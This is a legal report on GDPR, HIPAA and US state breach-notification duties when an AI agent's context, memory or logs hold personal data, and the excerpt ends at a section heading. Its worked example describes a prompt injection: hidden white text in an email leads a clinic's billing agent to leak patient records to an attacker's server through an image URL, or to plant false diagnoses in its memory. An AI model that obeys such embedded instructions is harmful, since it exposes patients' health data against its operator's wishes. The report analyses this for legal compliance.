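# Breach notification and data protection law when an AI agent's context held personal data

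## What an AI agent holds and what counts as a breach

Breach notification laws oblige an organisation that has lost control of personal data to tell a regulator, the people concerned, or both. In the European Union, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, every state has its own breach law, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) adds federal rules for health care. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, publishes guidance on the European rules. EDPB (2025) lists harms including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and loss of control over one's own data.

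Lawmakers wrote these rules with databases, stolen laptops and misdirected letters in mind. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal in several steps and uses tools such as email, databases or a browser. As it works, it copies personal data into several places, some of them on other companies' computers. An outsider who gets text into the model's input may be able to influence what the agent does with that data.

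In this report, "exposure" means that data reached, or could have reached, someone who should not have it, and "breach" means an exposure or other event that meets the definition in a particular law. Each law discussed below defines a breach slightly differently.

### Where the data comes to rest

A company that runs clinics might use an AI agent to handle billing questions. A patient emails to ask why her insurer refused to pay for an appointment. The company's software combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the patient's email into one text and sends it to the model, which usually runs on the model provider's machines. The model outputs a request to look up the patient in the billing database. The software runs the search, adds the result (name, date, reason for the appointment, insurance number) to the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. The agent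 then queries the insurer's claims service, drafts a reply, and may save a note for future use.

A model's context window is the text it receives at each step. Most models keep nothing between calls, so the software has to resend everything each time. If a task takes six calls and the database record arrives after the first, the same insurance number goes out in five prompts. The operator's software can discard the context window when the task ends, but the copies last longer.

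Long-term memory is stored outside the model, for example in a folder of files or a database, and carries information from one session to the next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a memory tool in which the model issues file commands and the customer's own application carries them out, on storage the customer chooses. Docker's *Memory Tool* uses a small database file, kept by default in the home directory of whoever runs the agent. In both designs the operator controls the store, and notes can stay there for years unless the operator sets an expiry date. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted alternative in which several agents can share one store and an audit log traces each memory to the agent and session it came from. A log of changes helps an investigator after tampering, but a log of reads is more useful after a theft.

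The operator's logs record what the agent and its components did, but the level of detail varies widely. One company logs every prompt and output in full, which creates another store of patient data. Another logs only the time, the tool and the destination, which can make it impossible to determine what leaked.

The model provider keeps copies too, largely to detect misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* set out terms for businesses that build on their models. In late 2026 the main periods were these:

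| Copy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's log of prompts | Up to 30 days by default | 30 days for its most capable models | May log prompts to detect abuse |
| Hosted agent session | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it | 7 days for the Deep Research agent |
| Cache that speeds up repeated prompts | Up to 24 hours | For the cache's set lifetime | Up to 24 hours |

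Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a general limit of 30 days for inputs and outputs, but up to two years for a conversation that the company's safety classifiers flag. OpenAI keeps data beyond its usual schedule when it has a legal duty to preserve it. Some customers can obtain "zero data retention", under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after answering. This mostly does not cover hosted agents. OpenAI excludes its agents service, and Anthropic excludes its managed agents unless the customer hosts them itself.

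Personal data can also end up in outside tools, the last place to check and the easiest to forget. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, points out that every call to an internet service is in effect a partial output, which the user may never see. For example, a search query can contain a patient's name. The guidance also counts logs as a kind of agent memory. Google Cloud stores queries derived from prompts for up to three days when an agent uses its search tool, and prompts and outputs for 30 days when it uses the maps tool. Customers who use those tools cannot switch the storage off. For tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging services into agents, OpenAI leaves retention to whoever runs the server.

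None of these copies is inside the model. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an application's memory feature, where someone can find and remove an entry, from memorisation, where a model retains training data in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights hold no separate record for each person, so nobody can simply look one up and delete it. The developer, not the clinic, controls the weights. All three providers commit not to train on business customers' data without permission. Under those terms, an insurance number in a prompt should never reach the weights.

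Memorised data also raises a different legal problem, because a model may be able to reproduce a person's medical record without ever having done so. KC and colleagues describe two views of this. On one, memorisation is already part of processing personal data and needs its own legal basis. On the other, it resembles data in a store that nobody has yet broken into. They take a middle position, in which memorisation needs justification from the start and the harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach. An agent's context or memory is a more ordinary case, because a copy exists in a known place and the question is whether anyone accessed it.

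### Who answers for each copy

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic company is the controller of its patients' data. The AEPD considers an outside model service that receives personal data in the course of the clinic's work to be a processor. But when a health facility's agent sends treatment costs to an insurance company's system, the AEPD treats the facility and the insurer as controllers, each responsible for its own handling of the data.

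These labels determine who must give notice first. According to the AEPD's *Guidelines on Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021), a processor must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay, and the controller then assesses the risk and makes any notification. The controller can hire the processor to do that work but remains responsible for it.

The processor is the company that contracts with the customer to provide the model, which may not be the company that developed it. Anthropic is the processor for customers who use Claude through its own interface, while Amazon is the processor for those who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

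HIPAA has its own two roles, covered entity and business associate. A covered entity is a health insurer, a clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data between formats) or a health provider that bills electronically. A business associate is a contractor that handles protected health information (PHI) for a covered entity. PHI is identifiable health information held by either. The two parties sign a business associate agreement, which may not cover everything the product can do. Anthropic excludes its managed agents from HIPAA coverage, and OpenAI excludes web search with live internet access. Anthropic does not block requests that include its browser tool, even though the tool is not covered, so a clinic cannot rely on the software to prevent uncovered use.

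### Three kinds of breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The breach can be an accident or an attack.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) sort breaches by what happens to the data:

- A confidentiality breach is unauthorised or accidental disclosure or access. An agent that posts patient records to a stranger's server causes one.
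- An integrity breach is unauthorised or accidental alteration. Hidden instructions that make an agent write a false diagnosis into its long-term memory would qualify.
- An availability breach is the accidental or unauthorised loss of access to data, or their destruction, as when an agent with file permissions deletes the appointment records.

One event can breach confidentiality, integrity and availability at once. In practice, confidentiality breaches are the most common. According to the AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026), the Spanish authority received 477 notifications through its online form in June 2026. Of these, 418 reported a confidentiality breach, 108 an availability breach and 20 an integrity breach, and some reported more than one type. Health data featured in 63 of the notifications. Integrity breaches may also be harder to notice, because a false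 note in an agent's memory looks much like a true one.

The AEPD's *Personal Data Breach* treats an intruder's login with a stolen but valid password as a breach of security, although some companies had argued that no breach occurred because the system worked correctly. The authority reasons that the GDPR protects the processing of data, not the machine, and that the safeguards had plainly failed to keep an unauthorised person out. The post is about passwords, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to cases where an agent used only tools it had permission to use and nobody cracked a password or exploited a software flaw.

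According to the AEPD, an email with malware that nobody runs is a security incident, but not in itself a personal data breach if it can have no consequences for anyone. An email with hidden instructions that the agent reads and ignores looks like the same case.

A breach also differs from merely unlawful processing. If the clinic company unnecessarily keeps notes on former patients for ten years, it probably infringes the GDPR's limits on storage, but it has no breach to notify because no data has been lost, altered or disclosed. The EU Court of Justice has held that unauthorised disclosure does not automatically put a business in violation of data protection law, as Out-Law's *GDPR cyber liability and compensation rights clarified by EU court* reports. A company with reasonable safeguards may therefore have to report a breach even though it broke no security rule. US state laws and HIPAA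 have their own definitions of a breach, which centre on confidentiality.

### The worked example: a clinic's billing agent

A company runs clinics in Madrid and Los Angeles. Its billing agent reads an email that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and sends part of its context to an outside server. This is prompt injection, in which text placed where a model will read it makes the model act against its operator's wishes. According to the AEPD, white text on a white background is enough, because the agent acts on it while summarising the email and no employee has to click on anything. The stolen data can leave as part of a web address when the agent tries to load an image from the attacker's server.

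At that moment the agent's context held the names, reasons for appointments and insurance numbers of 40 patients. Its long-term memory held summaries on 900 patients, including those 40.

| Patients | Madrid | Los Angeles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context window | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| In long-term memory only | 285 | 575 | 860 |
| All patients in long-term memory | 300 | 600 | 900 |

The company's log records the destination, but not the text sent or whether the agent had read its memory. If only the standing instructions were sent, the number of people affected could be zero. It could also be 40, or 900 if the hidden instructions made the agent load its memory first.

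Under its contract with the company, the model provider keeps prompts for 30 days and then deletes them. These copies could narrow the range a good deal. Each prompt repeats what came before it, so the last prompt before the transmission should show whether any memory summaries had entered the context. If the agent kept working, the next prompt should contain the transmitted text.

The company now has to work out the following:

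- Has it suffered a breach at all, while nobody knows what the text contained?
- Should it plan for 40 patients or for 900, and may it wait for the provider's copy before it decides?
- Did its time to notify start when the log recorded a strange destination, or when a person first read that entry?
- Does the GDPR protect only the 300 Madrid patients, or also the 600 in Los Angeles whose summaries sit in the same store?
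- Do a name, a reason for an appointment and an insurance number fall within the kinds of data that California's breach law covers, and how does that law fit together with HIPAA?
- If nobody broke into the provider's systems, does the provider owe the company a warning, or only the prompts?

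## When the GDPR requires notice

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a breach in three parts: a "breach of security", a harmful result such as unauthorised disclosure, and personal data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed". An event that lacks any one of these does not require notice under the GDPR.

A breach under the GDPR can be an accident or an attack, so the clinic company can treat the event as a breach before it knows whether someone tricked its agent or the agent made a mistake, such as misreading a genuine request and mailing a file to the wrong address.

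### Text that exists for a few seconds

Handling personal data in a context window counts as processing under the GDPR, even if the text stays in a server's working memory for only a few seconds. Article 4(2) lists collection, retrieval, consultation, use and disclosure by transmission alongside storage, and it sets no minimum duration. Before anyone saves a file, the clinic's software can retrieve a patient's data and transmit the data to the model provider in a prompt, and the model can use the data to draft a reply.

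The EU Court of Justice took the same approach to a much simpler tool in case C-659/22 (2023). It held that using a Czech app to check COVID-19 certificates was processing under the GDPR. The app scanned the code on a certificate and displayed the result to the person checking it.

Emptying the context window at the end of a task does not undo a breach that happened during it. It limits what a later attacker can take, but it also deletes the best evidence of what data has already leaked.

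### An agent that used only its permissions

The words "breach of security" are harder to apply. On a narrow reading, they mean that someone got past a safeguard, for instance by cracking a password or exploiting a software flaw. The billing agent did neither. It used the permissions the company had given it to read the database and load web pages. Article 4(12) lends this reading some support because it makes the breach of security the cause of the disclosure. If every unwanted disclosure were a breach of security, the phrase would add nothing.

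Under the broad reading, security means that data reach only the people who should have them, and anything that upsets this is a breach, even if every component worked as designed. The EDPB's examples of misdirected messages support this reading. Its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) work through 18 invented cases. In one, a public employment office emails jobseekers about training courses and mistakenly attaches a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 people. The EDPB treats this as a serious breach, although the sender was entitled to send email and the system delivered it correctly. It also finds a breach where a shop swaps two customers' packing slips, although the risk there is low. These examples show that permission to use a tool does not settle whether a breach occurred.

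Other parts of the GDPR support this reading. Article 5(1)(f) describes security as protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss, and Article 32, on security measures, lists the same harmful results as the definition of a breach. The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 say that a security incident can arise from an organisation's own processing, without an outside attacker.

EDPB guidance does not bind the Court of Justice, but two of the Court's judgments fit the broad reading better than the narrow one. In C-687/21 (2024), a customer bought an appliance on credit from the German electronics chain Saturn. An employee mistakenly handed the appliance to another customer who had jumped the queue, along with the buyer's contract, which showed the buyer's address, employer, income and bank details. The Court examined the mix-up as a question of data security and held that the employee's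 error did not by itself prove that the shop's safeguards were inadequate.

The Court had reached a similar conclusion in C-340/21 (2023), after hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. The intrusion alone did not prove that the agency's safeguards were inadequate, but the agency had to prove that they were appropriate. Both judgments treat whether data was disclosed and whether anyone was at fault as separate questions. A "breach of security" under Article 4(12) can hardly mean a violation of the duty to keep data secure, because a company would then have to find itself at fault before deciding whether to notify anyone.

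The word "unauthorised" limits the broad reading. If managers configure the agent to send patient summaries to a marketing firm, the disclosure may well be unlawful, but the company chose the recipient, so the matter falls under the rules on lawful processing. When an agent picks a recipient by itself, it is harder to identify a decision by the company. It would be a stretch to treat permission to load web pages as a decision that any server on the internet may receive insurance numbers. A workable test is whether the controller decided, in advance and for a purpose of its own, that this kind of recipient should have this kind of data. In the clinic example, the controller plainly made no such decision about the outside server.

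### Records with codes instead of names

The billing agent's prompts contained names, so they clearly held personal data. A more careful company might replace each name with a code before the text reaches the model and keep the key in a separate system, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. If only the coded text leaks, the question is whether to decide if it is personal data based on what the company can identify with the key or what the thief can identify without it.

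The Court of Justice dealt with a related dispute in *EDPS v SRB*, C-413/23 P (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had not told the shareholders and creditors that their comments might go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, found that the SRB should have told them.

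The Court held that pseudonymised data may fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to identify the people behind the codes. But the duty to tell people about recipients arises when the data are collected and is part of the controller's relationship with those people, so it depends on whether the controller can identify them. The SRB had the key, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

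The ruling concerned a duty to inform people about recipients, but extending it to breaches seems sound. Articles 33 and 34 also impose duties on the controller, and the clinic company can always match its own codes to its patients. Coded records that leak from its agent would therefore still be personal data for the company, and the leak would still be a breach.

The thief's ignorance of who the people are matters at the next stage, when the company assesses the risk. Codes reduce that risk less than they appear to. An insurance number identifies a person to anyone with access to the insurer's records, and a free-text note about a patient's job and rare illness may identify her to her neighbours. Guidelines 9/2022 warn that pseudonymisation alone does not make data unintelligible.

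### Two thresholds of risk

Article 33 requires a controller that finds a breach to notify the supervisory authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well when the breach is likely to result in a high risk. The threshold for telling people is deliberately higher because the EDPB wants to spare them a stream of warnings about minor events. If a breach is unlikely to result in a risk, the controller only has to record it.

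Under the EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022, controllers should weigh the type of breach, the sensitivity and volume of the data, how easily someone could identify the people affected, how many there are, and how severe the consequences would be for them. They should also consider the nature of the organisation and whether the people affected are vulnerable, as children are. The risk can also depend on who received the data, since a supplier who returns a misdirected file on request poses less danger than a thief. The EDPB considers harm likely when a breach involves health data.

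That is a strong starting point, but the EDPB does not apply it mechanically. Three of its invented cases show how the factors combine:

| Event | People affected | Tell the authority? | Tell the people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organiser sends a course list, with two participants' lactose intolerance, to former participants | 15 | No | No |
| A machine puts two customers' car insurance letters in one envelope | 1 | Yes | No |
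| An employment office attaches a file with social security numbers to an email | More than 60,000 | Yes | Yes |

The course list contains health data about two people but falls below both thresholds, because lactose intolerance reveals little and the recipients have no obvious way to exploit it. A breach is not exempt just because it affects few people. The insurance letter affects only one person but requires a report to the authority, partly because it combines a date of birth with an address and a vehicle registration number.

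Under Article 34(3), a controller need not notify individuals of a high-risk breach if safeguards such as encryption made the data unintelligible to the person who obtained them, or if the controller has since ensured that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

The encryption exemption will seldom apply when an agent leaks personal data. It may well apply if a thief copies an encrypted memory database without the key. But a model needs readable text, so the software decrypts the records before the agent uses them, and an agent that forwards its context sends them unencrypted. Even if the connection to the attacker's server is encrypted, the attacker has the key and can decrypt the data.

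### When the 72 hours start

The controller must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of the breach. The 72 hours include weekends and public holidays. A notice sent after that must give reasons for the delay.

Under Guidelines 9/2022, a controller becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB allows a short investigation to find out whether a breach has occurred, and the notification period does not run during it. A company that detects a possible intrusion and checks its systems becomes aware when it confirms that the intruder reached personal data. If a stranger proves that he has received a customer's file, the period starts then, because little remains to investigate. A company can be aware of a breach before it knows how many people are affected.

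These rules largely answer one of the clinic company's questions. A log line unread by anyone does not give the company reasonable certainty that a breach occurred, but the company cannot extend the deadline by leaving logs unread. The GDPR expects controllers to have measures that reveal breaches promptly, and the EDPB gives log analysers as an example. A company that ignores its alerts for a month may be accused of poor security, late notification, or both.

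When an agent sends out patient data, monitoring software or a second model might label the transmission a probable theft within seconds. If the alert reaches an employee's screen with the evidence attached, the short investigation could end almost as soon as it starts. The EDPB's examples do not cover an alert that only another program receives. It is safer to assume that an authority would ask when a person should have seen it.

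A processor must tell the controller about a breach even when the risk is low, but the GDPR sets no deadline in hours for doing so. In the EDPB's view, the controller becomes aware of the breach when the processor informs it.

A controller can be fined even if it notifies the regulator soon after its processor tells it about a breach. Twitter's American company, acting as processor, learned in late December 2018 that a bug had made some users' protected posts public. Its Irish affiliate, the controller, was told on 7 January 2019 and notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission the next day. The Commission held that the affiliate should have known by 3 January at the latest, because the companies' own procedure for passing on reports of breaches had failed, and fined it €450,000 in 2020. A company that relies on a model provider has good reason to check which mailbox the provider's warnings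 go to and who reads it.

The model provider in the clinic example may not know of a breach, because nobody entered its systems and it returned the model's output to its customer as usual. Without that knowledge, it has nothing to report under Article 33(2). If its misuse detection flags the exchange and an employee recognises stolen patient data, it should tell the company. In either case, Article 28 requires the contract to make a processor help the controller meet its breach duties, taking into account the information available to the processor. The company can therefore ask for the stored prompts even if the provider did nothing wrong.

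### What the company files and what it keeps

A notice to the authority describes the breach, including, where possible, the categories and approximate numbers of people and records. It also gives the likely consequences, the measures taken or planned, and a contact point. The EDPB adopted a common template for these notices in June 2026. Messages to individuals give much the same information in plain language, apart from the numbers.

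Few companies know everything the notice must include after three days. Article 33(4) lets them provide information in phases, and the EDPB encourages an early, incomplete notice. In one of its examples, a company reports a lost USB stick and later finds it misfiled on its own premises. The company can then update the notice and ask the authority to correct the record. Guidelines 9/2022 state that there is no penalty for reporting an event that turns out not to be a breach, and advise controllers to notify when in doubt.

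Controllers must record every breach in an internal register, including those that need no notice. Article 33(5) requires the record to cover the facts, the effects and the remedial action in enough detail for the authority to check compliance. The EDPB recommends that controllers also record why they decided not to notify. A company with a poorly logged agent may find this reasoning difficult to write, since not knowing what the agent sent is a weak basis for calling a risk unlikely.

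### Fines and claims for compensation

Violating Article 33 or 34 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines for late notice alone have been much smaller. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for notifying it 22 days late. Incomplete notices and records can bring larger fines. In 2024 the Irish commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach, including €8 million for leaving required information out of the notification and €3 million for inadequate documentation.

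A company that tells its patients about a breach may also face compensation claims under Article 82. In the Bulgarian case, C-340/21, the Court of Justice held that a person's fear that others might misuse her data can count as non-material damage, even if no one has misused it. The person must prove the damage, and the national court must check that the fear is well founded. To escape liability, the tax agency had to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm, and showing that criminals had carried out the attack was not enough.

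In the Saturn case, staff recovered the contract within half an hour, and the other customer apparently had not read it. The Court held that where the recipient demonstrably did not learn the data, the mere fear that he might have copied it is too hypothetical to count as damage.

The clinic company will find it hard to benefit from that limit. It would have to show that nobody looked at the data on the stranger's server, even though the stranger had made an effort to get it. The Saturn ruling also concerns compensation and does not change the duty to notify. Giving data to the wrong person is still a breach even if that person never reads it, although the risk may then be low enough that a company only has to record the breach in its register.

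### The Madrid patients under the present rule

Suppose the agent contacts the attacker's server on a Monday, and an employee first reads the log entry at 10:00 on Wednesday. She finds the email in the agent's inbox and reads its hidden instructions, which ask for patient records. By 16:00 she has also worked out that the agent's context held the data of 15 Madrid patients. The company knows all this even though nobody has seen the text the agent sent.

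That is probably enough for reasonable certainty. The company might prefer to wait for the provider's copy to confirm the content, but if the copy takes a week to arrive, that would far exceed the short investigation the EDPB has in mind. On this reading, the 72 hours end at 16:00 on Saturday.

The company needs to notify the AEPD about the 15 patients' data, and very likely the patients too. The data include the patients' names and their reasons for seeing a doctor. Unlike the recipients of the lactose-intolerance list, the recipient here is a criminal, who can use an insurance number for fraud or a diagnosis for blackmail. Writing to all 15 patients would take less time than judging how sensitive each appointment was, although a company could in theory argue that a routine check-up poses no high risk.

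The same duties apply to the other 285 patients if their summaries were leaked, but the company does not know whether they were. In its first notice to the AEPD, it can state both figures and report that it has asked the provider for the prompts, then correct the number later. Messages to patients are harder to correct, and telling 285 people that a criminal may have their medical details would cause needless distress if the agent never opened its memory. Waiting a day or two to tell them is defensible if the provider can supply its copy of the prompts in that time.

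If no copy exists, the company has to decide from the evidence it has. The EDPB warns in its ransomware cases that a missing log entry does not prove that no data left, at least where the attacker could have altered the logs. The clinic is worse off in one respect, because its log never recorded memory access. Unless the hidden instructions show that the attacker sought only the open task's data, the company would be wise to write to all 300.

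The GDPR may also cover the Los Angeles patients. Article 3(1) applies the regulation to processing in the context of a European establishment's activities, regardless of where the processing happens or the person's nationality or residence. If the Madrid office runs the agent and its memory store for the whole company, the European figures could become 40 and 900. If the Los Angeles clinics run their own agent and only rent space in the same database, the regulation probably doesn't cover their patients. Keeping the stores separate would have made this much easier to determine.

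### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that would change several of these rules. A separate part of the package, which amended the AI Act and postponed some of its deadlines, has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The GDPR part is still a proposal, so the 72-hour rule applies for now.

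The Commission wants controllers to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, the threshold that already applies to notifying individuals. According to Conventus Law, its proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and route notices through a single entry point, with a transitional clause until that is in place. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* notes that the 96-hour deadline applies only to notices to authorities. Controllers would still have to inform people of a high-risk breach without undue delay.

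The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen reports that the Council accepts the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline. It wants an entry point in each member state instead of a single EU-wide one. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of that position, lets governments build a new portal or connect existing systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run an information page to help organisations find out what they must report and where.

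The law firm White & Case (2026) expects limited benefits from a common entry point, even in the Commission's version, because one incident often triggers duties under several EU laws and the entry point would not cover all of them. A longer GDPR deadline would not extend the deadlines under other laws. For example, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers many health providers and requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

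Even with the higher threshold, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, would still require controllers to assess and record each breach. The EDPB would publish a list of circumstances likely to create a high risk and review it at least every three years. Controllers could not use the absence of such a list as a reason not to notify. The list could matter a good deal for agents, depending on whether it treats the theft of an agent's context as a separate category or leaves companies to reason from older examples.

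The definition of personal data has caused more dispute. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if someone else does. The proposal resembles part of the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, but it would make a general rule out of a finding tied to particular circumstances. The EDPB and the EDPS raised serious concerns about the GDPR changes in a joint opinion of February 2026, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). In June the EDPB (2026) welcomed several parts of the package but repeated that lawmakers should not adopt the new definition.

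The member states agree with the regulators on this. They want to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Cornelißen explains that under the added rules, coded data would not be personal for a third party who cannot identify anyone, but a processor would always remain subject to the GDPR.

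Under the Commission's definition, a model provider that received only coded prompts could argue that it held no personal data and therefore had no breach to report to its customer. The Council's version would rule out that argument. Neither version changes much for the clinic company, because it can identify its own patients.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. EU leaders had called in March 2026 for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, which is no longer realistic. The February date also looks uncertain, because Parliament's negotiations have paused over a split within its largest group, the European People's Party, according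 to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026 from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation.

### The same patients under the proposed rule

The Council's version would change little for the clinic's Madrid patients. Named health data in a criminal's hands probably create a high risk whether 15 people are affected or 300. The company would still have to notify the AEPD, but through a Spanish entry point, and write to the patients. Its deadline for notifying the AEPD would move from 16:00 on Saturday to 16:00 on Sunday.

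Some milder breaches would only need to be recorded in the register. These include the misdirected car insurance letter, which the EDPB wants controllers to report to the authority but not to the customer, and many small errors by agents, such as a reply that quotes another patient's invoice. The table compares the rules for five versions of the clinic's incident. Its less certain entries are judgements that an authority might not share.

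| What left the agent | Present rule | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, with no patient data | No breach | No breach |
| One patient's appointment time, to another patient who deletes it | Register only | Register only |
| Coded billing records of 15 patients, with the key still safe | Probably AEPD within 72 hours | Probably register only |
| Names, reasons for appointments and insurance numbers of 15 patients | AEPD within 72 hours, and the patients | AEPD within 96 hours, and the patients |
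| Memory summaries of 300 patients | AEPD within 72 hours, and the patients | AEPD within 96 hours, and the patients |

The proposal could also make notice less likely when a company has poor evidence about a breach. At present, the company must notify the authority unless it can conclude that a risk is unlikely, so missing records give it more reason to notify. Under the proposed wording, it would have to notify only if a high risk is likely. A company that knows some patient data got out, but not which fields or whose, could more easily decide that it has no grounds to consider a high risk likely. The AEPD might then learn of the breach only if it asked to see the register.

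## When US state laws require notice

State breach laws in the United States protect much less information than the GDPR does, but several of them leave a company less room to decide that a leak was harmless. California passed the first one in 2002, and the other states largely copied its design. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text, section 1798.82 of the state's Civil Code. A company that does business in California and owns the data has to notify people when all of the following are true:

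- The data combine a person's name (a first initial and last name will do) with an item on a fixed list. The list includes social security numbers, passport numbers, medical information and health insurance information. A username or email address with its password counts even without a name.
- The data are computerized. A stolen paper file falls outside the statute.
- An outsider has obtained the data, or the company reasonably believes so. The statute calls this an "unauthorized acquisition" that compromises the data's security, confidentiality or integrity.
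- The data were unencrypted, or the outsider probably got the key as well.
- The person lives in California.

Many states add a risk-of-harm test, which excuses a company from giving notice if it investigates and concludes that harm is unlikely. California has no such test. A company that has to notify more than 500 Californians about one breach must also send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general.

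The clinic's billing agent handles data on the list. Health insurance information includes "any unique identifier used by a health insurer to identify the individual", so a name and an insurance number are enough. The reason for an appointment is usually medical information, because that term covers a person's "mental or physical condition".

An agent also tends to create the combinations of data that these laws protect. A company might keep names in one database and insurance numbers in another, so a thief who copies only one of them doesn't get a protected combination. Once the agent has looked up both, its context window contains the name and the number together.

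If the clinic company's billing records use codes in place of names and leak without the key, the company would not normally have to notify people under California law, because the state's list of covered personal information requires a name. The records are probably still personal data for the company under the GDPR.

### Data that an agent read but may not have sent

California's notice requirement depends on whether someone acquired the data. The New York State Senate's *899 AA* requires notice when someone has "accessed or acquired" private information without valid authorization, so access alone is enough. Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 501.171* defines a breach as "unauthorized access of data in electronic form containing personal information", without mentioning acquisition. Florida seems to have chosen "access" deliberately, because an earlier statute on the Florida Senate's website excused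 an employee's good-faith "acquisition" of data, and the present one excuses good-faith "access". Connecticut's law covers both access and acquisition, and New Jersey's covers access that compromises the data.

| State | Event | Exception for low risk | Time to tell residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Acquisition | None | 30 days |
| New York | Access or acquisition | Only for inadvertent disclosure by authorised persons | 30 days |
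| Florida | Access | Yes, after an investigation and talks with law enforcement | 30 days |
| Connecticut | Access or acquisition | Yes, after an investigation | 60 days |
| New Jersey | Access | Yes, if misuse is not reasonably possible | No fixed number of days |

Suppose the hidden instructions make the billing agent load all its memory summaries and the model processes them, but the connection to the attacker's server fails before any data gets through. California law would not require the company to notify anyone, because no outsider acquired the data.

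It is less clear whether a law triggered by unauthorized access requires notice. A company could argue that only its own software opened the records. A regulator could reply that the attacker opened them through the software, just as an intruder opens files with a stolen password. Under New York's statute, a company deciding whether access occurred may consider, among other factors, signs that someone without authorization viewed, used or altered the information.

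The comparison with a stolen password is imperfect, because an intruder who logs in sees the files and this attacker saw nothing. If the records prove that the connection failed, the company has the better argument. If they don't show whether it failed, the company's argument would be weak, because New York also requires notice when the company reasonably believes someone accessed the data.

The same difference applies to tampering. An attacker who gets the agent to write a false diagnosis into a patient's file has altered the patient's data, which New York treats as a sign of access. California's definition mentions the integrity of data but still requires acquisition, so a false entry alone would not trigger notice there.

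### Can software be an "agent"?

Breach laws make an exception for a company's employees and agents. In California, "good faith acquisition of personal information by an employee or agent" is not a breach if it serves the company's purposes and the data isn't disclosed further without authorization. New York's exception, in Counsel Stack's *§ 899-AA*, covers good faith access as well as acquisition.

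"Agent" here is a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, and it probably doesn't include software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Florida's breach law supports this reading because it defines a "third-party agent" as an entity under contract to maintain, store or process personal information, which describes a model provider but not the model itself.

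Whether the billing agent is a tool or an "agent" in the legal sense makes little difference to the clinic company. If it is merely a tool, the company was reading its own records, so there was no unauthorised acquisition to excuse. If it is a legal agent, the exception stops applying once the data reach the attacker.

The question could matter more in New York when the disclosure was an honest mistake. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company there need not notify people of an inadvertent disclosure by "persons authorized to access private information" if it reasonably decides that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. The company must put that decision in writing and keep the record for five years. If more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, it must send the attorney general a copy within ten days.

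An AI agent is not a person, but a company whose agent emails one patient's invoice to another is a legal person and could reasonably argue that the agent's acts are its own. That argument would not let the company avoid giving notice in California. There, it must write to the patient whose invoice was sent to the wrong person, even if the recipient deleted it at once, unless it can argue that the mistake compromised nothing. Under the GDPR, the company might only have to record a similar mistake in its register.

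### Thirty days, and the vendor's warning

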